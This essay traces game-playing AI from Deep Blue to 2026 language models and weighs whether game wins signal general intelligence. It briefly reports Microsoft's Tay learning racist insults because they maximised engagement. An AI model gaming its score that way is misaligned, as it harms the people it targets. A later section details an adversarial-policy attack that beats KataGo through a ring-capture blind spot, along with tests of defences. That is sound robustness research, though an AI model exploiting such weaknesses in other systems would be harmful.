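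An imperfect simulator can still be useful, however. OpenAI's *Generalizing from simulation* describes training a robot's vision system on simulated scenes whose appearance varied at random. A system trained this way may treat the real world as one more variation, and OpenAI's worked on a physical robot. A program can also plan with a more abstract model. Caches to Caches' *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) points out that predicting every possible video frame hundreds of frames ahead is hopeless, but predicting what kinds of things might happen is much easier. These methods help when people roughly understand how the world behaves, but they help less with unknown biology, where nobody knows what to simulate.

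The lack of a clear score is harder to work around. AlphaZero only had to win, but a self-driving car has to get its passenger to the right place promptly, obey the law and give proper weight to human life. Somebody has to turn all of that into a number. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to engage people on Twitter. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine that Tay learned that racist insults engaged people best. Microsoft withdrew it within a day. More training would not have fixed this, because Tay was already doing well by its own measure, engagement.

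Some scientific problems resemble games. Chemists know the rules of protein folding roughly well enough to calculate particular cases, but a protein has too many possible shapes to check them all. Since 2008, hundreds of thousands of people have played *Foldit*, an online game that awards points for stable structures. The objection that real problems lack simulators and scores therefore applies to less of science than readers might infer from the table.

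### Performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, blamed exaggerated forecasts on the habit of judging general competence from one performance. This habit serves us well with other people. If a stranger gives us clear directions, we assume that the same person can tell us how to pay for the bus. Brooks made the argument before AlphaGo, in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), and developed it in an essay on seven mistakes in predicting AI (Brooks, 2017).

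Brooks gave the example of a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who can describe the picture can also say whether a Frisbee is edible, or whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the description but could not answer any questions. He thought words like "play" and "learn" encourage people to assume that a machine has these related abilities, because each word covers many abilities in people but only a few in a machine. Brooks said that AlphaGo and Deep Blue could not adapt to a small change in the rules, as a good human player can.

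Brooks was right about those systems, but some of his examples were soon out of date. He wrote that no program understood a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Within a few years, language models could write working programs, and similar models could answer his questions about the Frisbee. If we can infer little about a machine's wider competence from one performance, we can also infer little about how long that competence will take to arrive, so Brooks's argument doesn't support his own belief that AGI was very far off.

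Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still counted this confusion among the mistakes most relevant to AI hype. The confusion matters less when people can test a system on thousands of tasks, because they do not have to guess its competence from its performance on one.

### What AlphaZero had built in

DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputed this. Marcus, a psychologist, wrote cognition as a function of four things:

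cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing the world, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and only a minimal a, such as a rule for adjusting itself after a reward.

DeepMind's programmers gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, the layout of the board, Monte Carlo tree search, a network design that recognizes the same pattern anywhere on the board, and a procedure that exploited the game's symmetry. They dropped the symmetry procedure for chess, and Marcus counted that decision as another use of human knowledge. DeepMind's earlier Atari player had neither the rules nor tree search. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried it on Go and not reported a failure, but he had no evidence for this.

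Marcus argued that this built-in structure tied each trained program to one version of one game. A person who knows Go can play on a smaller board, try to lose on purpose, or say whether there are more black stones than white. AlphaZero would need retraining to do the first two and could not do the third. He concluded that AlphaZero's success showed only that its methods might work for two-player games with exact rules, no chance and no hidden information.

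Later programs needed less built-in structure. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned its own model of each game and searched with that instead of the rules. It used one design for both board games and Atari, a combination that Marcus had expected to need more built-in machinery than either did alone. KataGo learned to play on boards of many sizes with a single network. But both programs gained this flexibility through training, and neither can adapt to a new variation on the spot as a person does.

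### Buying skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explained why a machine's skill can be misleading. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which also works for other things. In Chollet's phrase, a machine's developers can instead "buy" skill, either by building in the knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by supplying an enormous amount of training data.

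Chollet illustrated this with a lookup table that stores situations and a good action for each. Given a new situation, the table returns the action stored for the most similar one. Adding examples makes the table more skilful, but its rule for judging similarity stays crude. He thought such a table could master any video game, given unlimited data.

That may be true in principle, but it is misleading about Go. AlphaGo Zero's longest training run had 29 million games. At 150 moves each, those games contain about 4 billion positions, out of 10^170 possible ones, so the program had to play well in positions unlike any it had stored or seen. As the roboticist Pieter Abbeel told Quanta Magazine, a program in this situation has to "generalize, capture the essence". Chollet called this local generalization, the ability to handle new cases of a familiar task. He distinguished it from broad generalization,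 such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and from the extreme generalization that lets people take up entirely new kinds of task. AlphaGo Zero was extremely good at local generalization but did not achieve the other two kinds at all.

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In simplified form, his measure is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

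Value is how much we care about the task, and skill is the level the system reaches. Generalization difficulty is how far a good solution goes beyond what worked in training and what the developers built in. Priors are the part of the solution the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. The full version also accounts for how likely each possible course of training is.

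Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, with value and skill both set to 1 and a generalization difficulty of 0.5. Each has priors of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second learns more slowly and needs 2.3, so it scores 0.5/(0.2 + 2.3) = 0.2. A match between them would be a draw, but the first is five times as intelligent by this measure.

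Chollet defined the last three quantities using the lengths of the shortest possible programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Legg and Hutter's measure cannot be calculated exactly either, but it makes no deduction for knowledge that developers supplied. Chollet did not claim that his was the only valid definition. Someone who wants a machine to do a particular job may care about its skill but not about how much data it needed.

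### Whether a match can be fair

Canaan and colleagues treated matches between people and machines as sporting contests and listed seven ways such a match can be unfair.

| Dimension | What the players would have to share | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The same view of the game | DeepMind's StarCraft II program at first saw all visible parts of the map at once, without moving a camera |
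| Output | The same ways of acting and the same reaction speed | OpenAI's Dota 2 program picked a target directly, while people had to aim a mouse |
| Experience | The same amount of practice | AlphaGo Zero played millions of games |
| Knowledge | The same reference material | Deep Blue had an opening book and endgame tables |
| Compute | The same computing power | Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second |
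| Psychology | The same exposure to fear and fatigue | Kasparov could get tired or nervous |
| Common sense | The same knowledge of the world | A person guesses that coins are good and fire is bad in an unfamiliar game |

People treat some of these differences as part of skill when both players are human. They praise a grandmaster for knowing more openings or staying calm, but may call the same advantages unfair in a machine. Trying to remove the differences leads to absurd results. The match could become one program playing itself if the human may use any aid the machine has, and the machine can't play at all if it has to give up everything that looks like mere calculation.

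Canaan and colleagues concluded that a completely fair contest would need an artificial opponent essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, and that success in any single game cannot establish human-level intelligence. The second conclusion is right regardless of fairness, because a program could win under perfectly equal conditions and still be unable to do anything else.

### The first step again

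In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, returned to the first-step fallacy that Dreyfus had taken from Bar-Hillel. She argued that people wrongly place narrow and general intelligence on one continuum, so any impressive result seems to bring the field closer to AGI. Her examples included a claim that Deep Blue was "the first step of an AI revolution" and IBM's description of Watson as a first step into a new era of computing.

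People are also poor judges of which tasks are hard. Moravec's paradox is that machines can match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but find it very hard to match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Moravec argued that this is because evolution had a very long time to perfect these skills, so people use them without noticing the difficulty. When DeepMind called Go one of the "most challenging of domains", Mitchell asked, "Challenging for whom?" She borrowed Marcus's example of charades, which people find easy even though it requires acting, language and an understanding of other minds.

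She also criticized the words researchers use. In 1976 Drew McDermott had advised them to call a program's main loop "G0034" instead of "UNDERSTAND", and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell found the same problem in David Silver's remark that AlphaGo, which had calculated a probability, "thought it would win" only towards the end of a game.

Mitchell's third example of a supposed first step towards general intelligence was GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. That description has held up much better for GPT-3 than for Deep Blue and Watson, because larger models of the same kind went on to do a far wider range of tasks. She also listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved harder than expected, but these companions became common soon afterwards. Telling Deep Blue from GPT-3 in advance would require looking at how each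 system worked and whether it was already gaining abilities that nobody had trained it for.

### Which arguments survive

The objections do different amounts of damage to the arguments from level, method and speed.

| Objection | From level | From method | From speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go is unusually convenient (Kurenkov) | Defeated | Limited to tasks with a good simulator and score | Limited in the same way |
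| Performance is not competence (Brooks) | Defeated | Stands | Stands |
| People built in much of the structure (Marcus) | Defeated | Weakened | Stands |
| Data can buy skill (Chollet) | Defeated | Weakened | Weakened |
| The contest is not fair (Canaan and colleagues) | Defeated | Stands | Stands |
| Narrow success is not a first step (Mitchell) | Defeated | Weakened | Stands |

Another problem with the argument from level is that we should expect a specialized machine to win at any well-defined task eventually. Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, written after the Lee Sedol match, compares this to diving. Swimmers have reached 331 feet unaided and 702 feet with fins and other simple equipment. People in machines have reached the bottom of the ocean, but no one takes this as evidence that a submarine is close to having general athletic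 ability.

Defenders of game results can reply that sceptics keep changing the test. Kurenkov pointed to Dota 2, and Quanta Magazine described StarCraft II in 2018 as a game that AI still could not beat, about a year before DeepMind's program beat professionals at it. This objection does not apply to Chollet, who said in advance that skill at any task known to the developers would not count. As an alternative, he published ARC, a set of puzzles whose test problems developers could not see beforehand.

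The argument from method holds up best because many of the objections are about trained programs rather than the procedure that trained them. Kurenkov compared AlphaGo Zero with Deep Blue as an expensive publicity project, but conceded that deep learning and self-play are inherently more general than Deep Blue's methods. Chollet's definition also separates the learning system, which may be intelligent, from the "skill program" it produces. He still maintained that mastering a game with unlimited data brings general AI no closer, which is too strong, since researchers can reuse a training method even if they cannot reuse the trained program. There was also some early evidence of transfer in 2018, when DeepMind's IMPALA learned 57 Atari games and 30 three-dimensional tasks, and practice at one seemed to help with others.

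Games also let researchers study one difficulty at a time, which was McCarthy's reason for comparing chess to the fruit fly. Canaan and colleagues note that if a video-game program had to work a physical controller with a robot arm, its makers would spend their time on robotics instead of planning. They add that after a win, researchers usually try to reduce the system's need for human knowledge or practice. An episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast that went on to discuss how language models learn still called AlphaGo "the cleanest worked example" of search, learning from experience and self-play. On this view, the convenient properties Kurenkov listed make Go useful for research, even though it does not represent the wider world well.

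None of the objections affects the use of chess or Go to illustrate what it is like to face a much more capable opponent. Unfair conditions may even improve the illustration, because real opponents rarely agree to compete on equal terms.

The argument from speed depends on practice being fast. AlphaGo Zero gained years of play in three days, but a car cannot gain years of real driving that quickly, and a clinical trial takes as long as the patients' illness does. Brooks also warned about extrapolating fast progress. The storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate, it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the doubling stopped once an iPod could hold a whole music library, and the best iPhone in 2017 had 256. He considered the success of deep learning an isolated event, with no law governing when the next would come. But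 he underestimated how much further the same methods would go with more computing power. Rapid progress of AlphaGo Zero's kind remains plausible in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many attempts quickly.

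## 2018 to 2024: video games, beatable champions and uses outside games

Dota 2 and StarCraft II are harder for a machine than Go in several ways. Players see only part of the map, play continues while they think, and a match takes thousands of decisions instead of about 150. OpenAI and DeepMind took up these games to test whether reinforcement learning would still work under these conditions.

### OpenAI Five

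In Dota 2, two teams of five players, each controlling one character called a hero, defend their own bases. A team wins by destroying a particular building in the other team's base. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, controlled each hero on its team with a separate copy of the same neural network. Each copy chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game, according to Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

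Unlike AlphaZero, OpenAI Five did not use tree search. It learned by self-play, with 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones. The reward for winning came only after thousands of actions, so OpenAI also rewarded intermediate successes, such as collecting resources. Team members who knew the game chose these intermediate rewards, which turned out to be important for training.

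Training used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, or about 7 × 10^22 calculations. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day. In ten months the program played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2, according to OpenAI (2019).

OpenAI also simplified the game. Its program could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and neither side could use items that let one player control several units. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy and controlled the courier, a unit that delivers them. Until August 2018, each hero had its own indestructible courier, which kept bringing healing items and let the program attack almost constantly. OpenAI switched to the normal single courier less than a week before the program played at The International, Dota 2's biggest tournament. The program lost to paiN Gaming, one of the world's top 18 teams, and to a team of Chinese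 stars. In *The International 2018* (2018), OpenAI said it thought the program mainly needed more training and bug fixes, and did not blame the courier change.

The next match supported that view. On 13 April 2019, after eight times as much training, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI had expected to need new kinds of algorithm for Dota 2, but found that existing ones worked with enough computing power. Teaching the program to play more heroes was harder. OpenAI trained it with up to 25, but by the OG match its play with the new ones had reached only about the 95th percentile of human players.

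The network's skill partly carried over between versions of the game. When the game's makers changed the rules, OpenAI adapted the trained network and continued training it, once just eight days before the OG match. But a new network, trained from scratch on the final version with a fifth of the computing, won over 98% of its games against the old one. The old network also cooperated with human teammates, although it had only practised with copies of itself.

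### The public games

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against the program. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Its wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned. Many of those people were losing, but some left before the main game had started. Without the abandoned games, the program won 4,075 and lost 42, or 99.0%.

One team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row. A team with a 1% chance of winning each game would have had a 1 in 10^20 chance of doing that, and even a team with a 50% chance per game would have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance. The team had almost certainly found a real weakness. ONE Esports reports that it consistently used split-pushing, a strategy in which players spread out and attack different parts of the map. Split-pushing makes sense against a program that, according to Berner and colleagues, relied heavily on large group battles.

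The day after the OG match, Irpan (2019) had predicted that somebody would find a "cheese strategy", a simple trick that the program handled badly. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said afterwards that nobody had found an easy one, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Both were more or less right. Split-pushing worked repeatedly for one team, but only 29 of the 3,193 teams won any games, and most players on those 29 teams held the game's highest rank.

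### AlphaStar

StarCraft II players build an economy and an army and command up to hundreds of units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play it. In such a game, self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who learns to beat rock with paper then has to learn to beat paper. DeepMind therefore trained a league of twelve programs. Three of them, one for each of the game's races, were the intended players. The others, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in those three or in the league as a whole. Each program used 32 TPUs for 44 days, so training the league on a single chip would have taken about 46 years.

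AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games, and this mattered much more than it had in Go. In a smaller experiment, DeepMind rated a version that made full use of human data at 1,540 Elo points and a version that used none at 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. Random exploration almost never produces the long series of actions needed to build and use a new kind of army, so the program had to learn from human games which strategies were possible.

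In December 2018, an early AlphaStar won 5–0 against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. It could play only one race, on one map, and TLO normally played a different race. It also saw every visible part of the map at once. MaNa then won an exhibition match against a version that had to move a camera as people do. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) attributes the earlier wins to better decisions rather than the wider view, because the camera version was almost as strong in internal tests. One loss by that prototype, after only seven days of training, is too little evidence to refute this.

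The final version of AlphaStar viewed the game through an in-game camera, had a limit on how fast it could act, and played all three races. It ranked above 99.8% of rated players in anonymous games on the public server. This is an excellent result, but it does not show that AlphaStar could beat the best players. Vinyals and colleagues also point out that the anonymous games did not measure how it would do against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

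### MuZero

MuZero could look ahead without the rules because it learned its own model of each game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide its model into three parts:

1. The first part turns the board, or recent pictures from the screen, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
2. Given a hidden state and a possible action, the second part predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
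3. The third part estimates, from any hidden state, which actions are promising and how much reward will follow.

MuZero chooses an action by running a tree search through these imagined states. Training then compares the model's predictions for the next five steps with the rewards that followed and the results of later searches. The hidden state doesn't need enough information to redraw the screen, so MuZero doesn't have to predict details that don't affect play.

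MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median improvement over random play was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the previous best program. Searching for longer helped much less in Atari than in Go, probably because MuZero's model of Atari was less accurate.

"The real world is messy and complicated, and no-one gives us a rulebook," David Silver said in the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*. MuZero partly answers the objection that real problems lack simulators. It could plan without the rules, although DeepMind still gave it the legal moves in the current position. But it still needed a game to practise on. For its best Atari results it played 20 billion frames of a game, or more than ten years at the console's normal speed, which was possible only because a computer can run the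 game exactly and with little computation. Schrittwieser and colleagues also left games with chance or hidden information to other methods or later work.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

Most tests of game programs measure average performance. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for the worst failures by training a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, but it practised against fixed copies of KataGo instead of itself, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

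The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo did little or no search. The researchers blocked the attack completely by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could not affect the result. They then trained a second attacker against the corrected program, which found a more serious weakness.

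A player captures stones in Go by occupying all the empty points next to them. The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, usually around a small group of the attacker's stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the attacker captures the ring, often only one move before. Human amateurs easily learn to see the danger.

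When KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than any person, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million simulations per move, which can take over an hour, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

Yet the attacker was so bad at ordinary Go that it lost to human amateurs. An Elo scale cannot represent this, because a 97.3% score corresponds to a lead of more than 600 points over KataGo, and an amateur who beat the attacker would have to be rated higher still. The ratings behind claims of superhuman Go are accurate for ordinary opponents, but they do not rule out a weakness that a very bad player can exploit.

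Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and the team's Go expert, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other people used the same method against several other leading Go programs.

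### What people had expected in 2016

During the Lee Sedol match, Yudkowsky compared spotting AlphaGo's mistakes to spotting an exploitable pattern in stock prices with the naked eye. He argued that if a person thinks one move is best and a superhuman program plays another, we should conclude that the person is wrong. After Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky qualified this claim for Go and used the term "Kasparov Window" for the period when a program's play is partly superhuman but still beatable.

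The KataGo results show that the window was still open for Go in 2022, six years later and with much stronger programs. In a ring position, a person who knows the trick can correctly say that KataGo is making a mistake. Yudkowsky's original rule was still reasonable for most positions. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before a machine found it. Pelrine learned it from the machine's games.

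The Go results are not direct evidence against his rule in chess, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move.

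Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of Wu's defence and two others. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they replaced KataGo's network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that the older design might learn to judge whether stones are safe by a method that fails on large groups.

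| Defence | Simulations per move by the defended program | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

These attackers all used some form of the ring. Another attacker used a different method and beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 simulations. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing.

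The defences did help. After the nine rounds, one newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one known attack also took little compute. But KataGo learned to handle only the versions of the threatened ring it had seen, and a slightly different shape could beat it again. A beginner learns the general idea after a few examples. This is good evidence for Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence, because in this case a program with superhuman skill generalized worse than a novice.

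The transformer failed, so the type of network is probably not the cause, though a much deeper network might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that practises only against itself rarely meets a strategy it would not use. AlphaStar's exploiters were meant to solve this problem, but it is unclear whether they did because the anonymous games did not test it.

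These results make games a weaker illustration of a contest with a superintelligence, because they show that a much stronger player can lose to a much weaker one. However, the attackers could play as many games as they needed against an opponent that never changed, an advantage that people might not have against a superintelligence. A person who lost to the ring once would watch for it in the next game, and an intellect that surpassed people in virtually all domains should do the same.

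### Uses outside games

DeepMind says in *AlphaZero and MuZero* that the two programs are "now helping us solve real-world problems". For each real-world use, it matters whether the new system reused a trained player, the algorithm that trained that player, or only the team and its money.

| System | Task | What it took from games |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's robotic hand | Turning a block with its fingers | The large-scale training software used for OpenAI Five |
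| MuZero for YouTube | Compressing video | MuZero's algorithm |
| AlphaTensor | Finding faster ways to multiply matrices | AlphaZero's algorithm, with changes |
| AlphaDev | Finding faster sorting programs | AlphaZero's algorithm, with changes |
| AlphaFold | Predicting the shapes of proteins | Mostly the team and its money |

None of these systems reused a trained game-playing network. AlphaZero's chess training did not carry over to matrix multiplication, so DeepMind had to train a new network for it.

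On YouTube, MuZero chose how to compress each frame of a video. It reduced the amount of data by 4% without loss of quality, according to DeepMind (2023). That saving is modest, but valuable for a company that sends out so much video. By early 2022 YouTube was using MuZero for most of its videos, and Fortune (2022) called this its first full-scale business application. The US Air Force had used an open-source version in 2020 to control the radar on a U-2 spy plane.

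AlphaTensor, which DeepMind published in 2022, turned the search for more efficient ways to multiply matrices into a game for one player. The usual method takes eight multiplications to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. In DeepMind's game, each move adds one multiplication to a procedure, and the aim is to get exactly the right product in as few moves as possible. For 4-by-4 matrices in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, AlphaTensor found a procedure with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method needs.

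AlphaDev followed in 2023. Its moves were single processor instructions, and its reward depended on whether the resulting program sorted numbers correctly and how fast it ran. It found slightly shorter programs for sorting a few numbers at a time, and engineers added them to a widely used C++ library. DeepMind reported that sorting became up to 70% faster for very short lists, but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items.

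AlphaTensor and AlphaDev are the best evidence in this group for the argument from method, because essentially the same algorithm that mastered Go produced new results in computer science. They also support Kurenkov's view of where that algorithm works, because a computer can check a multiplication procedure exactly and can run and time a sorting program as often as necessary. Similarly, a computer can measure the size and quality of compressed video. AlphaProof, DeepMind's later theorem prover, also worked where a computer could check every step.

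AlphaFold is the most important of these systems for science and draws least on game-playing methods. The version that solved much of the protein-folding problem in 2020 learned from protein structures that laboratories had already worked out. It did not play against itself or search a tree of moves. Like AlphaGo, it used deep neural networks, but most AI systems did by then.

DeepMind's announcement of AlphaStar cited AlphaZero and AlphaFold together as progress towards systems that would help solve scientific problems. That is a fair description of the company's work, but AlphaFold's success is not evidence that learning to play Go leads to learning biology. Success at games probably helped DeepMind recruit researchers and keep Google's support, and so may have helped pay for AlphaFold. The same would have been true if the company had first become famous for something else.

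## 2020 to 2026: general systems that did not come from games

The first AI systems with broad abilities were language models. Like AlphaFold, they learned from data that people had produced, in their case text. Their success challenged both sides of the dispute over games.

### Breadth from predicting text

A language model is a neural network that reads the start of a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, averaged over a huge collection of text:

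loss = −log p(the token that actually came next)

If the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after "The capital of France is", the loss is 0.69, and at 0.9 it falls to 0.11. This training involves no opponent, no reward for winning and no tree search. People write about nearly everything they do, so a network that predicts their text well has to learn some geography, grammar, arithmetic and programming.

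GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training. Although it wasn't trained specifically to add, it got almost all two-digit additions right, 80% of three-digit ones, and only about a tenth of five-digit ones. The same network could also translate and answer quiz questions, so it had the transfer between tasks that AlphaZero lacked.

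People who extrapolated from AlphaGo had mostly stressed self-play, which seemed to make accumulated human knowledge unnecessary. Language models were far more general than AlphaGo Zero, and they depended completely on that knowledge. In hindsight, the part of AlphaGo most like a language model was the network trained to imitate human moves.

The sceptics were right that a Go-playing program was not an early version of a general system. But many of them, including Brooks, also expected general systems to be a long way off, and that prediction was much less accurate.

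### Language models at the chessboard

Soon after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, people tried it at chess. It blundered constantly and made illegal moves, as The Spectator recalls. Later models improved, but very unevenly. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an online table, rates about 140 combinations of models and settings from their games against each other and against chess programs of known strength. Its scale is that of the chess website Lichess, where the lowest possible rating for a person is 400. These are some of its ratings in mid-November 2026:

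| Player | Released | Rating | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | November 2026 | 2,243 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 2026 | 2,178 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 1,996 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 1,867 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (OpenAI) | September 2023 | 1,643 | 118 | 99.6% |
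| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | November 2025 | 1,430 | 39 | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 501 | 55 | 96.8% |
| Random legal moves | – | 400 | 2,003 | 100% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 6 | 204 | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | November 2022 | −500 | 299 | 47.8% |

GPT-4 rates below a program that moves at random partly because of the rules of the test. A model that makes an illegal move gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game. GPT-4's first attempt at a move was illegal about one time in eight, while the random program never loses that way.

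The best model plays like a strong club player, with a rating equivalent to about 2,130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. That estimate is based on only 13 games. Its true Lichess rating could plausibly be anywhere from 2,038 to 2,449, so its lead over a Google model nine months older may be luck.

Chess strength has not tracked general ability. The chess ratings of OpenAI's models fell from 1,430 to 501 between November 2025 and April 2026, even as the models improved at most other things, and then rose to 1,996 by September. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, is still stronger than most later models, although it does no reasoning before it answers. A plausible explanation is that OpenAI tuned it to continue text rather than hold a conversation, so it can play chess by continuing the written record of a game.

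Ratings also depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's model o3 has 1,334 points in the Lichess table and about 1,686 on a human scale in results reported by Chessdom. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 models, and o3 scored best, with 758 at low reasoning effort. Only the strongest models in that test reliably beat random play. Some of the same models were excellent at competitive programming.

General models are weak at chess because companies have had little reason to train them hard at it. Their network design does not prevent strong play. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a language-model architecture that its developers trained on chess to an estimated rating of 2,630, which is grandmaster level.

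In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a small language model that has a chess Elo rating of 2,697 and explains its moves. It contains a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which rates 2,987 by itself, and it learned to put the engine's judgement into words. Without that network, the language model rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026).

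Chess skill and general ability therefore do not always go together. Stockfish plays chess far better than any person but can do nothing else, while GPT-6 Astra does research-level mathematics and plays chess about as well as an ordinary club member.

### Game Arena, Pokémon and World of Warcraft

In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena, where language models play games against each other. The announcement quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* said that they played "not very well atm!" Google's reasons for using games resembled Shannon's, but Google added that a game gets harder as the opponents improve. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google also hoped for new moments like AlphaGo's move 37.

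In the first chess final, on 7 August 2025, o3 beat Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, 4–0 (*Elon Musk's Grok loses to Sam Altman's OpenAI in AI chess tournament*, The Independent, 2025). By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the table. Kelly wrote in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) that the models' recorded thoughts used familiar ideas such as pawn structure and king safety, and that their approach mirrors human play. Such explanations are weak evidence of how a model chooses its moves, since Queen also writes sensible reasons even though its skill comes from a chess engine.

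Kelly also conceded one of the sceptics' points, that chess gives players complete information, which people lack in the real world. Game Arena therefore added poker and Werewolf, a game in which villagers talk to work out which players are secretly werewolves. The two Gemini models led at Werewolf as well. General models were still much weaker than Libratus at poker. When o3 won a five-day contest among nine of them in 2025, most played reasonably but struggled with bluffing, position and basic arithmetic, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*.

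The early Pokémon games tested whether a model could pursue a goal over many thousands of steps. The player explores a world, trains creatures and defeats eight gym leaders and then a champion. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten three gym leaders, while a model from the year before had failed to leave the house where the game begins. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* that May. Google reported that this run took 813 hours and that a second took about half as long after changes to the software connecting the model to the game. A person usually needs around 30 hours. The software also gave Gemini information from the game's memory, because the model was poor at reading the screen.

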